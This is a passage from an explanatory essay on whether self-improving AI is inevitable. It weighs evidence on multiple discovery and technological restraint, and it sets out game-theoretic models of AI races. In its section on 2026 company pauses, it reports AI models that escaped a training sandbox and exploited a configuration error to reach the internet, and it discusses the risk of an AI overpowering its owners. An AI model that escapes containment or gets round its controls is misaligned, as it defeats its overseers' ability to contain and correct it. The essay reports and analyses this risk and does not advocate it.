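*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple discovery as one in which two or more people independently, and often simultaneously, arrive at a similar theory or invention. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a famous early list by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) draws largely on 148 such cases and concludes that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance.

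The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), treating multiples as the normal case and discoveries made only once as the exceptions that need explaining. He had found 261 examples of multiples, according to Potter (2025) in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that appear to have a single discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton still thought talent mattered, because a genius does the work of many other scientists and so speeds up progress.

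A discovery that several people could have made may be credited to only one of them, because rivals usually stop looking once somebody publishes. This makes Merton's hypothesis hard to test, since a discovery with only one discoverer doesn't count against it, even though a discovery with two supports it.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize quote him but leave out the condition about attention, writing only that invention follows quickly once "the prerequisites fall into place". They assume that economic incentives will always supply that attention. That may be true of a profitable technology, but attention also depends on funding,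 fashion and law.

Critics of the counting object that it isn't always clear whether two people invented the same thing, or whether they worked independently. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear made it.

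The lists also don't give the total number of inventions. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) argues that they show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. Similarly, a list of 150 people who had each won a lottery twice wouldn't reveal the odds of winning.

Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from a whole population of ideas and measure how many were duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publication, so researchers can see when two teams are working on the same protein. This happened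 with 2.9% of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved only about 0.02% of patents.

These rates imply that most ideas would not be published by anyone else within twenty years. If the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in that time is 54–67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the databank received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy uses a 10% annual chance as an illustration for important work, which lowers the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years to 12%.

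Potter took about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 105 of them (55%), he found more than one plausibly independent effort, counting failed attempts and descriptions of a mechanism that could have worked. For 72 (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate varied little between types of invention, and Potter saw no clear change in it over time.

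This is strong evidence that important inventions rarely depend on one person, but it doesn't support the most sweeping claims. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Yet Potter found no second inventor for 85 of the 190 inventions, even under his loosest definition. Missing records could make his count of inventions with more than one independent inventor too low, and undetected copying could make it too high. His list also includes only inventions that somebody made, so it can't show how many possible inventions everyone missed.

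### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Multiple discovery and invention* (1979), asked whether multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person, come from the spirit of the age, genius or chance. In a chance model of the kind he developed, researchers make many attempts, each with a small probability of success. No discovery is due at a particular time, and some have two or three discoverers by luck.

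The usual formula for this situation is the Poisson distribution. If researchers make each possible discovery λ times on average in a given period, the probability that they make a particular one exactly k times is:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Suppose λ is 1, so that there are as many successes as possible discoveries. Because the successes are spread unevenly, researchers miss 37% of the discoveries, make 37% once and make 26% more than once. A historian sees only the 63% that somebody made, and about 42% of those are multiples (26.4 ÷ 63.2). The historian might conclude that inventions are inevitable, although researchers missed more than a third of what they could have found.

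| Average times made (λ) | Never | Once | More than once | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Clancy's 2–3% is close to the top row, where researchers miss nearly all possible inventions. Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9, with 41% of possible inventions missed. His looser figure of 55% corresponds to an average of about 1.4, with 24% missed.

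These are illustrations rather than estimates, because the model gives every discovery the same chance. Unequal chances can make the impression of inevitability even more misleading. If researchers solved each of 100 famous problems five times on average, and each of 100 obscure ones 0.05 times, about 92% of the solved problems would have been solved more than once, but nearly half of the 200 would remain unsolved.

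Researchers can test the model without knowing how many discoveries everyone missed. When λ is 1, there should be three discoveries with exactly two discoverers for every one with exactly three, and this ratio falls as λ rises. Simonton could therefore compare the formula with lists that contain only multiples. But if historians notice a discovery with three claimants more readily than one with two, the estimate of λ will be too high.

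The share of discoveries missed also depends on the length of the period, which in the model is roughly the time before news of a discovery spreads and rivals stop looking. If researchers keep up the same effort, that share falls from 37% after one period to 14% after two and less than 1% after five. So frequent multiples are easier to reconcile with Bostrom's claim about the long run, as long as people keep trying, but they don't show that everything possible gets invented quickly.

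### Inventions that came late

Some inventions took much longer to arrive than the Mechanize argument would suggest. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, a history of the laser, scientists could have built one in the 1930s, but nobody did until 1960. Craftsmen were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe.

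Techniques can also disappear. Drago mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that tracked the heavens. Nobody built anything similarly complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* defends the determinist view. Jason Crawford argues that we should measure an invention's delay only from when it is technically possible, reliable enough to be useful, and able to find buyers at a price they will pay. For example, captains couldn't read distant flags until ships carried telescopes, which helps explain why naval flag signals came so late even though anyone can wave a flag. Once these conditions are met, people still have to think of the idea, find money and experiment. Crawford considers a delay of several years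 normal for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries before that. He couldn't immediately think of a delay that his model doesn't explain.

Crawford's model may explain too much. His causes of delay include the number of researchers, the money available and moral taboos, such as the old disapproval of labour-saving devices. Almost any delay fits one of these. If they all count as prerequisites, then "inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist" is nearly true by definition, and is no longer evidence that human choices are unimportant. His timescales are still useful. The two-year gap for GPT-4 is what he would expect in a rich, crowded field with fast communication, such as today's AI research.

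### Isolated societies

Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the best test of inevitability would be to rerun history and see whether the same inventions appeared, and suggests that the early histories of separate continents are a partial substitute. These histories show convergence, since several civilisations developed metallurgy, bureaucratic states and cities without learning from one another, and people invented writing independently three or four times.

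But Barnett and colleagues list the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish without also listing the differences, so the denominator problem applies here too. For example, Spain had ocean-going ships and an overseas empire, while Aztec power remained regional. Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles, but nobody there used carts or wagons. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state and coordinated in other ways.

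Whoever is right about the llamas, the example counts against a simple version of determinism. Mesoamericans had the idea of the wheel, good roads and heavy loads to move, but they didn't adopt wheeled transport. The example is weaker evidence against the claim that a technology spreads once its advantage is large, because a wheelbarrow on rough ground may not have been much better than a porter.

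Scientists' research has also diverged in modern times when politics separated them. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% from earlier levels. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. If discoveries came in a fixed order, both sides should have continued along the same path.

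The Cold War lasted longer, and its evidence is more mixed. Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely touched. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned, after the Iron Curtain fell, that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. But the influx of Soviet results didn't obviously transform American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides had found them independently. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge would have developed in much the same way under different historical conditions, but that the finer details would have differed.

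### Designs and sequences

People can also reach the same capability through different designs. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on natural gas. It attributes the success of electric motors to the power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier. Economists call this path dependence. An early lead brings a design more customers, suppliers and repairers, which make it harder to displace even if a rival was just as good at the start.

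The essay concludes that nothing in technological change is historically necessary. The refrigerator example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since kitchens would have had cold food either way. In a similar case from biology, Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes, and Drago answers that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Both are correct, which suggests that sight is more predictable than any particular arrangement of eyes.

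The order of inventions is also less fixed than Mechanize claims. Drago argues that governments and investors supported renewable energy for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. The space race brought people to the Moon long before ordinary markets would have paid for the trip. These examples are compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, but not with a fixed order of invention.

The same invention can have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was difficult, and the technique changed Europe far more than it changed China.

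Single decisions can matter too. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack. Another officer might have followed protocol and set off a nuclear war. Petrov's story is a good reason to doubt that the future of civilisation is fixed, but it is weaker evidence against the popular claim that self-improving AI will arrive unless a catastrophe prevents it.

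More broadly, Drago argues that nothing could refute the Mechanize thesis. Mechanize first writes that technologies appear almost spontaneously when conditions are right, but later limits the claim to technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage. If people haven't developed a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage wasn't large enough or that not enough time has passed. The thesis would be testable if its defenders said beforehand which technologies have such an advantage and gave a deadline for each.

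### What convergence supports

The historical record supports predictions about broad capabilities better than predictions about particular designs or dates. In 1870, a well-informed person could reasonably have expected people to send speech along a wire one day. But that person could not have used the history of simultaneous inventions to predict which device would do it, or that lawyers for two inventors would file patent papers on the same day in 1876.

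Self-improving AI is a broad capability that many people already regard as important. According to Clancy's evidence, goals of this kind attract several independent efforts. If self-improving AI is feasible and the research continues, the failure of any one laboratory probably won't prevent it. But the first system to automate AI research could be developed from today's language models or be something quite different, and it could take two years or several decades to arrive.

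Convergence can't show that self-improving AI is feasible, because lists of multiple inventions include only things that turned out to be possible. Alchemists in many countries spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, but the number of people trying wasn't evidence that any of their methods would work.

The lists also mostly record people who were free to pursue an invention and hoped to gain money or credit from it, so they are little help in predicting what rivals would do under a ban.

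## Can societies refuse a technology that rewards those who build it?

Vinge objected that anyone who obeys a ban loses to somebody who doesn't. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same argument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his view, published in November 2026, that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, can show when this argument about incentives works.

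### When building is the best choice

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to build self-improving AI or hold back. In the table, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

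The table leaves out the possibility that the builder loses control of what it has built. Suppose that whenever at least one country builds, both suffer an expected loss of D points, meaning the probability of losing control multiplied by the damage. If D is 2, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2), but still prefers to build if B builds (0 against −1). With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than 1/D, which is one half when D is 2 and one tenth when D is 10. If D is less than 1, A should build regardless of what it believes about B.

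In this table, A never gains by holding back alone, however large D gets, because it suffers the loss whoever builds. That can change if two racing projects are more dangerous than one. If A's entry would make both sides cut their safety work, and this would add more than one point to A's expected loss, A should hold back even if B is building.

Vinge's premise that competition defeats every ban is therefore correct only for some payoffs. People who accept it usually assume the payoffs in the first table, where the winner keeps control of the prize.

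### How a race makes the technology more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. No team considers dropping out, and each chooses only its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

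A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider n teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

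s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. A few values give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (μ) | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
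| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to one another. It is also safer when their abilities vary widely, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who check that a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how far along it is.

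The model assumes that every team enters the race, so it can't show that a race is inevitable. It also assumes that a disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. A government that regarded human extinction as much worse than losing to a rival would be more careful than the teams in the model.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence by using the assumptions behind the case for it. People who want an American crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument.

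If superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid that danger if its rival didn't realise what was at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments do. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work on such a large scale. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose.

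The country that finished first would also be at risk, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's too. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Automating AI research could provide that speed, but it would leave engineers little time to develop ways to control the AI. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

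Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing is rational. Suppose, for illustration, that American leaders think there's a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. Changing their minds requires lowering the 20% estimate, which means giving them a way to check what China is doing.

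Inspections work best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet these conditions because it would need the largest data centres. They don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, and they accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make even a superintelligence project harder to detect.

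Self-improving AI may already be hard to inspect, because companies use AI coding agents for their own research and also sell such agents to customers. Inspectors could notice a giant training run, but they would have much more trouble telling whether the agents in a data centre were writing software for a bank or for the next AI model.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate when a moratorium would be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

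In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. A country should pause, if it expects its rival to pause, when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L ÷ (1 − s) − 1

and it should pause even against a rival that is racing when

C ≥ s × W × (e^B − 1) × L ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all), and L is the country's chance of losing if both sides choose the same policy. The 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe is s. B is the boost from racing against a rival that has paused. It equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology.

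Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty (σ) at 0.1. Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

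Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as victory is good would be far above all these thresholds. But the result depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. A government that doesn't believe the surveys will use a different figure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as evidence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

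The "moratorium" in the model is also more limited than the word suggests. When both countries pause, one of them still wins the contest, but safely. The rational policy in the model is therefore patient development, which would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

Analysts also dispute how much the winner of an AI race would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. It also cites analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters much. If either view is right, the winner's advantage is smaller and restraint is easier.

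Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. People who believe there is a race point to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's plan isn't government policy, but in a trust dilemma American leaders act on what they believe about China, so a mistaken belief could be enough to start a race.

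### Technologies that people have held back from

Models can show that restraint would be rational, but not that real governments and scientists are capable of it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people often slow down or give up valuable technologies. AI Impacts studies such cases, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people tend to assume. Abandoned projects leave fewer traces than finished ones, so a casual look at history makes technology seem harder to resist than it is. A list of successful refusals makes it seem easier to resist than it is, because the list leaves out the bans that failed.

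| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | How a breach could come to light | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | A genetically related child for some people who can't otherwise have one | IVF, donors, adoption | A DNA test, if somebody suspected | Since the late 1990s |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Defectors, spies, unusual outbreaks | Treaty in force since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach |
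| Spread of nuclear weapons | Protection from invasion | A nuclear-armed ally | Inspectors, satellites, earthquake sensors | Treaty in force since 1970, with several new nuclear powers since |
| Nuclear power | Steady low-carbon electricity | Coal, gas, hydropower, wind, solar | Nobody can hide a power station | Varies: in Italy since 1990, in Germany since 2023 |
| Solar geoengineering tests | Knowledge of a cheap way to cool the planet | Emission cuts, adaptation | Satellites for large releases, but small ones are easy to miss | Non-binding international decision in 2010 |
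| Mirror life | Research and possible medical uses | Mirror-image molecules made by chemistry | Unusual purchases, colleagues, publications | Since a warning in 2024 |

Human cloning is probably the best example of lasting refusal. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned human reproductive cloning. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced a verified human clone, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. But the bans have never faced much pressure, because few people want a clone and no army needs one. A related taboo was broken in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies. He needed only a small team to do what most of his profession opposed, and he later went to prison.

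**Biological weapons** offered governments a more obvious advantage. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and signed an international convention banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

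The Soviet breach is strong evidence that a government may cheat on a treaty if it doesn't expect to get caught. But the American experience counts against Vinge's competition argument. The United States refrained from building biological weapons while the Soviet Union built them, and it didn't suffer the defeat that the argument predicts. It still had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons would have added little to its security.

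Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and many other countries with the money and skill have never built any. Alliances helped, since a country under American protection had less need for a bomb of its own. Inspections also helped, though Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

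Most countries have not built nuclear weapons, but the United States did because it thought it was racing Germany. The popular claim about self-improving AI would come true if even one developer built it. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is therefore encouraging for limiting how many countries have a dangerous technology, but less encouraging for keeping that number at zero.

The same problem applies to nuclear power. Italy and Germany closed their reactors while France continued to get most of its electricity from them. Italy and Germany could give up nuclear power because they could burn gas or import electricity from their neighbours instead.

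Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned a small balloon experiment for years, cancelled a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Indigenous Saami people and others, and ended the project in 2024. They were seeking knowledge rather than profit, and everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet, so no rival gained much when they stopped. Meanwhile, a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The amounts were tiny, but the episode suggests that public opposition restrains universities more than start-ups.

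**Mirror life**, meaning organisms made of mirror images of natural molecules, is the closest of these cases to the second payoff table. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. An accident would threaten the builder as much as anyone else, so there is little to gain from being first to make them. But nobody could make a mirror bacterium when the warning came, and nobody can yet, so the fact that none has been made in the two years since is weak evidence of restraint.

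### Are substitutes and slow rewards the whole explanation?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, explain such cases by arguing that people can give up a technology if something else does the job nearly as well or if its advantages take a long time to arrive. They say nuclear power has close substitutes, while cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a competitive edge. They consider nuclear weapons the real test because nothing else was nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

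This explanation fits the table fairly well. Nuclear power, biological weapons and most uses of mirror life had substitutes. The rewards of cloning were small and slow, and those of geoengineering went to everyone. Only nuclear weapons offered a large, quick and exclusive advantage, and they are the only technology in the table that a country raced to build. If self-improving AI offers a similar advantage, cloning and geoengineering are poor guides to how governments will respond.

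Their other examples are less convincing. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. All three efforts failed, but in each case the authorities were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed. A smuggler could carry the design of a machine in his luggage, but not the design of a system that nobody has built yet. These cases are therefore better evidence of what would happen after the first self-improving AI than of whether anyone could prevent it.

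People can also create substitutes, as they did with renewable energy, Drago's main example. He argues that the worse a technology's side effects are, the bigger the market for an alternative. His alternative for AI is systems that help people work rather than replace them. Such systems might reduce the demand for full automation in offices, but they're less promising for AI research itself. A laboratory that wants to beat its rivals has little reason to keep using slow human researchers if machines can do the work.

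A stronger reply is that Barnett and colleagues count only the advantage to the builder and leave out the chance of losing control. Nuclear weapons are dangerous, but a bomb doesn't act on its own, so the countries that built them could expect to keep the benefits. If the owner of a self-improving AI can't expect that, the technology is more like mirror life than nuclear weapons. The disagreement is then about how controllable self-improving AI would be, and the history of other technologies can't settle that.

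Barnett and colleagues do accept that people may be able to delay a technology, and rule out only giving it up entirely.

### Pauses by companies in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The first payoff table predicts this, since a company that stops alone falls behind. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work later that year.

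*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI also acted on early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

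OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, engineers fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company plans to keep its most advanced models offline during training until it has adequate safeguards.

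Anthropic's delay was longer and didn't follow an accident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delay might have worried investors. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up part of the lost time.

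These decisions show that companies can stop expensive work while competitors carry on, contrary to the simplest version of the competition argument. But the companies didn't quit the competition. Their pauses lasted from days to weeks, and they could resume when they were satisfied with their own repairs.

### Proposals for a slower pace

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. He wanted independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the leading laboratories then signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after the essay, the United States had no new laws on the subject.

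On 30 November Amodei published a second part, in which he asked Congress for binding rules, including independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step.

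The waiting period would limit the speed of self-improvement without preventing it. In the earlier example, the first generation takes ten months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, so twenty generations would take about 49 months. A 90-day wait between generations would raise that to about 106 months. However fast the machines became, they could produce no more than about four generations a year, though each generation could still bring a large improvement.

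Amodei (2026) opposes a pause, both because of the competition with authoritarian states and because he thinks careful developers can change the odds of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In terms of the payoff table, he thinks companies can make D small enough for building to be worthwhile. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

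Critics doubt Amodei's proposals for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Slowing down is less risky for a leader than for a laggard, as Roussel and colleagues' model also implies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example, and that this encourages others to race.

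OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow the release of models, and that it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But delaying a model's release does not stop a company from building it.

Some politicians support a lasting refusal, including Casar and Sanders, who have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new frontier models entirely, according to Ya Libnan. No leading AI company has adopted that position, and Congress hasn't passed the ban.

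### Governments in 2026

A ban in one country would not stop its rivals, so a lot depends on the United States and China. Trump has mostly talked about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

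However, the two governments agreed in September to hold regular discussions, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They use different names for these talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue", though both describe a channel for reporting serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about limiting superintelligence.

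The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

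Such contacts could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and in a trust dilemma even a modest rise in confidence can change a country's best choice. But each side learns through an incident channel only what the other decides to report. The measures announced so far don't limit how powerful an AI system either country may train, and they don't let either inspect the other's data centres. Without inspections, American leaders who worry about a secret Chinese project have the same problem Western governments had with Soviet biological weapons, and Chinese leaders have just as much reason to worry about an American project.

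## Could AI self-improvement fail or stall?

Even if every government and company wanted self-improving AI, it might not arrive. Machines might be unable to do AI research. Or they might do it well, but each improvement could be so much harder than the last that progress slows anyway.

### Can a computer do research?

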